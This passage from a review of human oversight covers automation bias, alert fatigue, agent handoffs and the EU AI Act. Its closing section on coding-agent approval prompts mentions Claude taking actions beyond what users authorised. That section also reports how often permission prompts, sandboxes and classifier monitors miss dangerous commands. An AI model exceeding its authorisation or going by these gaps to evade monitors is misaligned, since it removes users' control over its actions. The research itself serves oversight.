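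A summary can also lose a warning. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tests agents that receive another agent's handoff without the full policy behind it. In the standard set-up, the receiving agent must stop for an explicit obstacle, such as a missing approval, but may continue past a caveat. If the summary turns the obstacle into a caveat, the agent can do something the policy forbids. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar loss of doubt. An agent may be considering several explanations, but if the handoff form has room for only one, the recipient can't see that another was nearly as likely. Both problems suggest giving prohibitions and rival explanations their own fields instead of relying on a free-text summary to preserve them.

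The obvious remedy is to hand over the full record of the work. In *Handoff Debt* (2026), coding agents taking over an interrupted task needed 57% to 59% fewer steps with the previous agent's full record than with only the files, and 20% to 46% fewer with notes. The share of tasks they solved improved less, and less consistently.

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, found that giving a new model the full record of the previous model's work can do harm. The researchers switched between a cheap and an expensive model partway through software repairs, using one pair of models from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The new model always inherited the edited files, but only sometimes the record of how the first model had produced them.

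| Tasks solved | Claude models | GPT models |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 60.7% | 58.7% |
| Switch to the expensive model, with full record | 69.2% | 67.5% |
| Switch to the expensive model, files only | 72.4% | 79.7% |
| Expensive model alone | 79.2% | 83.7% |

When the cheap model went first and passed on its full record, the expensive model made up less than half of the gap between the two. Removing the record helped, especially with the GPT models. For the Claude pair, discarding the first attempt and letting the expensive model start again was cheaper and more accurate. The full record did help when the expensive model went first and the cheap one finished. A plausible explanation is that a capable model's reasoning guides a weaker one, but a stronger model given a weak model's reasoning repeats its failed approaches.

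The experiment tested models rather than people. A human expert can skim or ignore a record, and may need it to find out what the agent broke. Still, the experiment gives a reason to separate facts, such as which files changed and which tests failed, from the agent's theory of the problem. The expert could see the facts immediately and open the theory later.

### Should the expert see the AI's answer?

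The same question arises when a model defers a single image. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people whether there was an animal in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, using 80 photographs on which the AI had deferred. With each one, participants saw a notice that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, both or neither. The table shows how often they were right. The figures for photographs with a prediction are approximate because they come from averages in the paper.

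| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No deferral notice | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Deferral notice | 61.9% | about 59% |

The notice helped, and Bondi and colleagues think this is because it made people concentrate harder, though they didn't measure how long people spent on each image. The prediction did harm because, without the notice, an incorrect prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, while a correct one raised it by only 5.1. People usually agreed with the AI already when it was right, so it had more room to mislead them than to help.

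The size of the harm depends on the researchers' choice of photographs, which they selected so that the AI was right on exactly half. In the full set of deferred images it was right on 57.7%, and at that rate the same two effects would lower accuracy by only about 0.7 points. If people reacted to the prediction in the same way, it would help once the AI was right on more than about 63% of deferred cases. The practice round may also have made participants too trusting, since the AI was right on nine of the ten practice examples.

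This could explain why predictions helped with both the birds and the hotel reviews in Section 1. Those were ordinary cases, and the model was right on 73% of them, whereas deferral selects cases where the model is weak. The break-even figure won't carry over exactly to other tasks, but DERM's suggested diagnosis was wrong for most of the biopsied lesions in Section 1, which is a good reason not to put it at the top of a dermatologist's screen.

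Bondi and colleagues don't expect their exact results to hold for other data, other uses or people with more expertise. When two specialists who work with these photographs took the same survey, the deferral notice helped both, but the other effects differed. An organisation should therefore run the comparison with its own experts. Until then, it is safer to show the notice and the facts of the case, let the expert record an opinion, and then reveal the AI's answer. Anything urgent, such as a possible melanoma, should still be visible from the start so that the case doesn't wait in the queue.

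### When people don't make the call

One weakness of written rules is that people often don't follow them. *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals either to introduce an emergency team with written calling criteria or to continue as before. Hospitals with the new team made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the others. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care admissions was 5.31 per 1,000 with the team and 5.86 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

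One explanation is that staff didn't use the team enough. They called it to only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. The criteria may also have been poor. *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, the plan for a later trial, reports that fewer than half of the patients who needed urgent intensive care had met the criteria. Together, these figures imply that the written rule led to a call for fewer than 15% of urgent admissions. According to the same critique, staff in both groups referred about 90% of patients who met the criteria to intensive care doctors anyway, so the new rule may have added little.

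The problem persisted after MERIT. Difonzo (2019) reviewed 31 studies in *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* and found that staff called late or not at all for between 21% and 57% of patients who met the criteria. Late calls were associated with higher death rates, although some calls may have been late because doctors had already decided against intensive care. Many nurses followed the hierarchy and phoned the ward doctor first. Others feared criticism or believed they had the situation under control.

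*We Don't Want to Cry Wolf* (Fitzgerald, Sears and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with six nurses at a Canadian hospital, describes how nurses make the decision to call more complicated than the rule requires. Earlier studies it cites found that nurses fear being reprimanded for an inappropriate call and look for more evidence before making one. In *Nurses' Communication of Their Critical Thinking, Clinical Reasoning and Clinical Judgement*, a nurse who did follow the protocol admitted to dreading the phone call, and a doctor on the receiving end called it a "box checking exercise".

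In Nottingham, only 586 (6.5%) of the 8,971 sets of evening and weekend observations that scored 5 or more led to an urgent medical review. One reason is that nurses measure a sick patient repeatedly, so one illness can produce many high scores. Some patients already had a treatment plan, and others had reached the limit of what treatment could do. Experienced nurses also filtered the alerts before they reached a doctor. Without that filter, doctors would have had about 49 reviews a day from these patients instead of fewer than four. But 7.3% of the patients who never had an urgent review died in hospital, and Gonem and colleagues couldn't rule out that some of them should have had one.

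Automatic escalation would spare a nurse the awkward phone call, but it would also remove the nurse's judgement about which calls to make. A hospital can keep that judgement and still find mistakes in it by asking staff to record a reason whenever they don't escalate a case that meets the rule. A reason such as "Treatment plan already in place" takes seconds to enter, and a reviewer can later check whether it was true.

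## When does the expert stop checking the machine?

An organisation that pays an expert to review an escalated case gets little for its money if the expert just agrees with the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by recalling a healthy woman because software rated her mammogram as suspicious. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine didn't flag it.

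*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the early experiments and found both errors among beginners and experts, and in individuals and teams. It concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent the bias. Later experiments with doctors mostly support these findings, although experience protects people from some mistakes better than from others.

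### Why people stop checking

The simplest explanation is that checking takes effort. People defer to a machine more often when its answer is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of generative AI in medical education. Sánchez suggests this is why AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that spot, but checking a well-written argument for a diagnosis takes almost as much reasoning as making the diagnosis. This is a hypothesis, since the trials didn't measure why doctors accepted or rejected advice.

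People also learn to trust a machine that keeps being right. They monitor it less well when its reliability is steady than when it varies. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reproduces this and several other established findings in a simulation. Such trust is reasonable on average, but it doesn't help people spot the particular case where the machine is wrong.

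The strongest evidence is that people check machines less well when their attention is divided. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people monitor automation poorly while doing other tasks by hand, and that simple practice doesn't solve the problem. They think attention is also central to automation bias. A specialist who has a queue of AI-sorted cases to review during a full clinic is in this position.

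Diffused responsibility, in which each checker leaves the work to the other, is the explanation with the weakest support. Teams do show the bias, which fits this explanation, but team members could also share the same trust or the same distractions. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice and were told it came from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, so at least part of the problem is how people take advice from anyone. The law gives doctors little guidance, because they may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for ignoring a right one.

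### When the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

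| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists never rated these images without a suggestion, so part of each gap comes from correct suggestions helping them. The overall scores are still discouraging. At these rates, the very experienced radiologists would get about 71% of the 40 images right and the inexperienced ones about 62%, compared with 70% for someone who copied every suggestion.

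Doctors who use language models make the same kind of mistake. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in using language models and evaluating their output. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, but for half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The effect on the three altered cases was probably larger, because both groups had sound advice on the others.

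The trial had no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the training helped. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice harmed physicians' decisions or only failed to improve them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that did include that comparison. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made their decisions less accurate than those they made without AI.

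Very experienced people are sometimes not misled by AI errors at all. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI, which falsely marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) on some scans. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. Thirty readings per group is a small sample, but the result makes sense because a false mark shows experts where to look, and they can recognise a harmless variation in an artery.

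### When the machine misses something

When an AI fails to mark a problem, it gives the expert nothing to check. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of ten NHS breast screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial system that marked suspicious areas. The researchers had chosen many cases on which the AI was wrong, including 14 cancers it had missed. On those cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. They also fixed their gaze on slightly fewer points per second (0.44 with the AI and 0.47 without it).

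Even on 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows an example in which six of ten readers marked a false finding when working alone, but only two did so with the AI, even though the screen displayed three false marks. Readers may have dismissed the marks and also been reassured by the absence of marks elsewhere. Taib and colleagues advise setting the AI's threshold to avoid missed cancers, but more marks take more time to review. Readers spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none.

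The AI was wrong far more often in all these experiments than it would be in practice, with errors in 30% of Dratsch's test images and nearly half of Taib's cases. Frequent mistakes should make people suspicious, so they might accept an even larger share of the AI's errors in practice, where errors are rarer. On the other hand, people may check less carefully in an experiment because no patient is at risk. In the Swedish mammography trial in Section 4, radiologists using AI still chose not to recall most of the women it rated as extra-high risk. They also found more cancers with AI, so its help outweighed any detections they lost to automation bias.

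### How two checks become one

Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of cases and an expert reviews every case. If the expert misses 10% of the errors, regardless of what the model said, 1% of the final answers are wrong. If the expert accepts half of the errors because they came from the model, 5% are wrong. The table also includes the rates from Dratsch's experiment, on the assumption that the expert never changes a right answer to a wrong one.

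| Reviewer | Model errors left uncorrected | Final answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the model | 10% | 1% |
| Accepts half of the model's errors | 50% | 5% |
| Very experienced, as in Dratsch | 54.5% | 5.5% |
| Inexperienced, as in Dratsch | 80.2% | 8% |

In the terms of Section 1, the review raises accuracy by nine points when the expert is independent but by only five when the expert accepts half of the AI's errors. At £17 a review, an independent review is worthwhile if a mistake costs more than about £190, but the less independent one is worthwhile only if a mistake costs more than £340. An organisation that measures *e* by testing its experts without the AI will therefore overestimate what they add once they can see its answers. It should test them under working conditions and look separately at the cases the AI got wrong. The flight-planning experiments in Section 5 suggest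 that adding a second reviewer who sees the same suggestion may not restore independence.

Improving the model can make the checking worse. Suppose its error rate falls from 10% to 2%. A reviewer who handles 50 cases a day used to meet five errors and now meets one, so there is less reason to look hard. If the reviewer used to catch 90% of errors and now catches half, 1% of the final answers are still wrong, even though the model makes a fifth as many errors. The checking can then get even worse, because a reviewer who doesn't check finds no errors, which seems to confirm that the model needs no checking.

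Experts find it even harder to stay attentive when checking cases that a good filter has left unflagged. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening*, tested a system in eastern Taiwan that sorts photographs of the mouth into green, yellow and red. In their main analysis, 3,932 results were not red, and only four of these were high-risk lesions. A reviewer who passed all 3,932 without looking would be right 99.9% of the time but would miss four of the 16 high-risk lesions in the study. Looking properly at each result for ten seconds would take about 11 hours in total, or nearly three hours for each high-risk lesion found.

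Three specialists found the four lesions, but they could see the AI's output as they worked, so they and the AI may both have missed others. Anyone who reviews a sample of unflagged cases to find a system's mistakes has the same problem. Hiding the AI's label and mixing in flagged cases would make the review more independent.

### Does skill fade?

Experts who rely on a machine for months might also get worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied this at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in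 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The Hospitalist reported that detection fell at every centre, though by very different amounts.

Whether the endoscopists lost skill is disputed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so a heavier workload could explain the fall (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The figures also imply that more than half of the later procedures used AI, and nobody assigned patients to it at random. Those who had a colonoscopy without AI may therefore have differed from earlier patients in ways that the researchers' adjustments missed.

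The Hospitalist's figures imply that endoscopists working without AI found about six advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per 100 colonoscopies in both periods. They may therefore have missed mainly less dangerous growths, although this comparison rests on only about 50 advanced adenomas in the first period and 40 in the second. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the evidence inconsistent and cites a prospective trial in which endoscopists neither gained nor lost skill.

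The fall at the Polish centres is probably real, but lost skill is only one explanation. Endoscopists may have become less watchful once they were used to working with the software, and watchfulness might recover faster than skill. Following the same doctors through several weeks without AI would help tell the two apart.

A lasting loss would lower the escalation threshold. In the example from Section 3, where *R*/*W* is 0.05, a fall in the expert's accuracy from 95% to 90% lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85. The system then keeps more cases, so the expert gets less practice and may become even less accurate. An organisation that updates *e* regularly should therefore check why *e* has fallen before lowering the threshold.

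### Which remedies work

Asking experts to record an opinion before they see the machine's answer is easy and sensible. The military planning study in Section 5 gives the practice some support, and an organisation can use it to measure how often people switch from a right answer to a wrong one. But it could also make experts ignore good advice. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, physicians scored a median of 74% on complex written cases with ordinary resources and 76% when they also had GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have held on to their first impressions, though the trial didn't test this. A hospital that adopts the practice should therefore ask for a second look whenever the expert and the machine disagree.

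The wildlife experiment in Section 7 gives some reason to hide the model's answer on cases it has deferred. Making the advice optional is a weaker measure. About 70% of the physicians in Qazi's 2025 trial chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, and the wrong advice still lowered the group's scores. No group in the trial saw the advice automatically, so making it optional may still reduce the harm.

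A system can make the expert wait before accepting its answer, but the extra time helps only if the expert uses it to check and knows enough to find the error. Sánchez cites research in which missing knowledge caused diagnostic errors about as much as biased thinking did, and efforts to correct the bias alone gave inconsistent results. Waiting also adds to the workload, since a ten-second delay on each of 1,000 cases takes nearly three hours in total.

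**Explaining the answer.** The evidence conflicts on whether explanations reduce automation bias. Human-AI Coevolution, a website that summarises research, describes a simulation in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms. When the AI was deliberately wrong, the radiologists showed automation bias in 36.1% of cases without explanations and about 17% with highlighted images. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't reduce the bias consistently and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. The pooled experiments in Section 1 found no significant benefit either. Many explanations are approximations that a separate method produces after the prediction, so they can be convincing without showing how the model reached its answer. But a radiologist can easily compare a highlighted area with the image.

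The best result comes from a trial of warnings about particular cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave six cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, to 72 physicians trained to use AI. The advice contained serious errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy score with a red, amber or green light. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

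Three language models from different families scored each case, so the light was a second opinion from other machines. These models may be good at spotting errors that researchers have inserted into one model's answer. But if all the models make the same mistake, the light would be green on a wrong answer and could make the bias worse. The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the lights together, so it can't show which one helped. A hospital that wants to try this could first count how often the other models catch its own system's real mistakes.

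Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags to keep screeners alert and to measure how many they catch. A hospital could do the same with wrong AI answers, provided it reveals each one before anyone acts on it. This would give reviewers errors to find when real ones are rare, but the argument for it in AI-assisted medicine rests more on reasoning than on trials. Measuring one reviewer would also be slow. A reviewer who handles 50 cases a day, with one planted error per 100 cases, needs 100 working days to see 50 errors. If the reviewer accepts half of them, the true acceptance rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. Pooling results across a department would give a useful figure sooner.

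Periodically returning control from the machine to people prevents complacency, and *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats this as well established. Nobody knows how often doctors would need to practise without AI. Sánchez proposes regular checks of their performance without it, but calls the right frequency an open research question. Practising on live patients can also harm them, because doctors may miss more disease without AI. In a trial of 685 patients that Sánchez cites, endoscopists found adenomas in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they didn't. If a similar department turned the software off for one colonoscopy in ten, it would miss adenomas in roughly 14 more patients per 1,000. Radiologists can avoid most of this harm by practising on old images with known outcomes.

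### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely too much on its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The article calls over-reliance "automation bias" and stresses it for systems that give people information or recommendations for a decision.

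None of this applies yet in December 2026. Sánchez sets out the new timetable, which follows an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026. Many systems were originally due to comply six days later. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that score loan applicants, now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, which include most medical AI, apply from 2 August 2028.

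On the evidence so far, awareness is a weak safeguard. The physicians in both of Qazi's trials had trained in evaluating AI output, but wrong advice still misled many of them in the first trial. A provider that wants to show effective oversight would do better to measure how many of the system's errors its users catch.

Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. That rule stops one reviewer from copying the other, but both still start from the system's proposed match.

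## How do too many alerts change what people do?

Suppose an AI system screens 10,000 cases, of which 100 are real problems. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, it raises 90 true alerts and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of the alerts are real. A stricter threshold might lower sensitivity to 75% and raise specificity to 99%. The system would then raise 75 true alerts and 99 false ones, so about 43% of them would be real.

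The looser threshold finds 15 more problems than the stricter one, but this helps only if someone acts on the alerts. The table assumes that staff act on 60% of alerts under the looser threshold and 95% under the stricter one, and that they are equally likely to act on true and false alerts.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 90 | 75 |
| False alerts | 495 | 99 |
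| Share of alerts staff act on (assumed) | 60% | 95% |
| Alerts staff act on | 351 | 165 |
| Real problems caught | 54 | 71 |

The stricter threshold catches 17 more problems with less than half the work. The looser one would do better only if staff acted on more than 79% of its alerts. In Section 7, the share of unanswered escalations was fixed, but here it depends on the threshold. An organisation that sets its threshold from error and review costs without measuring how people respond can therefore choose the wrong one.

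The result also depends on staff being unable to tell true alerts from false ones. If they acted on 90% of the true alerts and 55% of the false ones, their overall response rate would still be about 60%, but they would catch 81 problems and the looser threshold would be better. A low response rate can mean alert fatigue, in which people respond less as alerts become frequent and mostly false, or that people are good at picking out the alerts that matter.

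### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known example of a model with too many false alerts is one that Epic Systems released in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use Epic's software. The model scored patients every 15 minutes. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

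The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

The AUROC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that the two sides defined sepsis differently. Epic used billing records and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well by that standard if it recognises patients who clinicians already suspect have sepsis, but an alert about those patients adds little.

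In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original model at the same sensitivity.

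The new model is clearly better, but it doesn't necessarily send fewer alerts. At Michigan, it flagged about 19% of visits, judging from these figures, which is almost the same share as the original flagged in the earlier study. It caught a larger share of sepsis cases, although the two studies defined sepsis differently. The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model cannot score them reliably. They made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model flagged only about 42% of all cases there.

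The number of alerts also depends on how often the system repeats them. To find one patient who will develop sepsis within 12 hours, a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the total, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues, but most of the remaining alerts would still be false. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

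Neither study measured how often staff ignored the alerts. They show that hospitals had the conditions for alert fatigue, but not how much of it there was.

### What makes people override alerts

Drug alerts provide more direct evidence. When a doctor prescribes electronically, software can warn about allergies, dangerous combinations or wrong doses, and the doctor can usually override the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. At two Saudi hospitals described in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, staff overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts. On the wards, the software raised more than three alerts for every drug ordered.

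In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in New York primary care. Over three and a half years, these clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept alerts. But the acceptance rate for reminders fell by 30% for each extra reminder per visit, and by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year.

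If the number of reminders caused the fall in acceptance, adding one could reduce the total that clinicians accept. The typical clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. Raising that to 4.2 while cutting the acceptance rate by 30% would mean about 8% fewer accepted reminders. However, the analysis compared different clinicians and did not change how many reminders anyone received. Clinicians who received more drug alerts also accepted more reminders, which fits poorly with the idea that they were overloaded. Ancker and colleagues suggest that this may be because their patients were taking more medicines.

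Ancker and colleagues found no sign that people simply get used to an alert. Only one of six new reminders became less effective after an early peak. It was for flu vaccination, and patients seen later in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to settle the matter, and in an earlier study they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

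### Fatigue or good judgement?

Ignoring an alert can be the right decision. With the costs from Section 3 (20 for a review and 400 for a mistake), checking is worthwhile if more than 5% of alerts are real. At 15%, staff should check every alert, and at 2% they should check none, unless they can tell which alerts are more likely to be real.

People often do something in between, called probability matching, and respond to alerts about as often as the alerts turn out to be real. Someone who responded to a random 15% of the alerts under the looser threshold would catch only about 14 of the 90 problems it flagged. This reaction to false alerts is predictable, but it is unreasonable when every alert is worth checking.

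Expert reviews suggest that doctors have good reasons for overriding some alerts but not others. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts agreed with 63% to 100% of overrides of allergy alerts and 0% to 95% of overrides of drug interaction alerts. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of US primary care, reviewers judged 158 of 496 overridden interaction alerts inappropriate. The most common danger was a sharp fall in blood pressure.

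Some clinicians do distinguish between alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken this type of drug before, but only 4% when the patient hadn't. They accepted between 60% and 66% of the alerts every year from 2020 to 2024, with no steady decline. These alerts were rare and specific, which may be why clinicians kept reading them. But a drug can still harm a patient who has tolerated it before, so some overrides may have been mistakes.

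Expert reviews can't show whether a doctor read an alert before dismissing it. If 70% of alerts are unnecessary, a doctor who dismisses them all unread will be right 70% of the time. A better test would randomly vary how many irrelevant alerts people receive while keeping the important ones the same. People who are using good judgement should keep responding to the important alerts. If they respond to fewer of them, researchers could give them a break to help find out why. Tired people should recover after a rest, while people who have learned to distrust the alerts should keep ignoring them until the alerts become more accurate.

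Asking people whether they feel fatigued may not reveal whether they rely on the alerts. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant reported no fatigue because staff did not rely on the alerts at all. A hospital that surveyed only for fatigue might conclude from that answer that its alerts were working well.

### Approval prompts from coding agents

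AI coding agents write software and run commands on a user's computer. Many ask for permission before doing anything that could cause damage, so a user may see dozens of prompts in a session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI in which an agent takes 10,000 actions, 720 of which would normally need the user's approval. An automated reviewer rejects only seven of the 720. If the reviewer is right, a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of the prompts. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval,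 so they still pay attention to some requests.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study that tested attention more directly. Partway through each session, it replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Adding the testers' refusals would have raised that total to only 943.

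The planted commands are better evidence of a problem than the approval rates, because every one was dangerous and approving it was always a mistake. But the fall during a session could reflect tiredness or a growing belief that the prompts were harmless. The testers were also working on a test project, where a mistake would do them little harm. Unless Anthropic randomised when the dangerous prompt appeared, testers who saw it late may have differed from those who saw it earlier.

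People also turn prompts off when they get too many. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users automatically allowed any command beginning with "python", which lets an agent do almost anything. A rule that triggers too many prompts can therefore provide less oversight than one that triggers few.

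In 2026, developers responded by making agents ask people less often. The coding tool company Cursor lets its agents run freely inside a restricted environment, called a sandbox, and ask only when they need to leave it. These agents stop 40% less often than agents without a sandbox. OpenAI added a second AI agent that reviews requests to act outside the sandbox. In the example with 10,000 actions, this reviewer rejected seven requests. The first agent found a safer alternative for four of them and asked the user about the other three, so interruptions fell from 720 to three.

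Anthropic introduced a similar system called auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default for individual and team plans in August. It allows, without checking, harmless actions such as reading files, as well as edits within the user's project. A fast classifier screens everything else, and a slower one rechecks whatever the fast one flags. If the system blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, it returns control to the user.

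The second look reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary actions. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17% in a test on 52 real examples of Claude doing more than the user had authorised. With so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic says the system is a clear improvement for people who had turned off the prompts, but arguably a step backwards for people who read every prompt.

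Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that automated review is better than constant prompts, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment got through. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

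### Fewer alerts, and different levels of alert

The obvious remedy for too many alerts is to remove the ones nobody acts on. In one hospital study that Ancker and colleagues cite, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant drug alerts. The share of alerts they accepted therefore doubled, from 7% to 14%, but this may only reflect the smaller number of alerts. If pharmacists accept 7 of 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 that they always override, they will accept 7 of 50, or 14%, without changing their behaviour. Removing the alerts still saves time, but to show that attention improved, the hospital would need to find that pharmacists accepted more of the remaining alerts than before.

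Before retiring an alert, a hospital should find out whether it reaches the right person at the right time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to verify the medicines a patient takes at home, which appeared when doctors began that step before the pharmacist had finished. Doctors had good reason to dismiss the reminder, but the hospital needed to fix its timing rather than abandon the check.

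Another option is to interrupt people only for the most serious alerts. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital that uses three levels of prescription alert.

| Level | What the doctor must do | Alerts in 2024 | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
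| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 97% |

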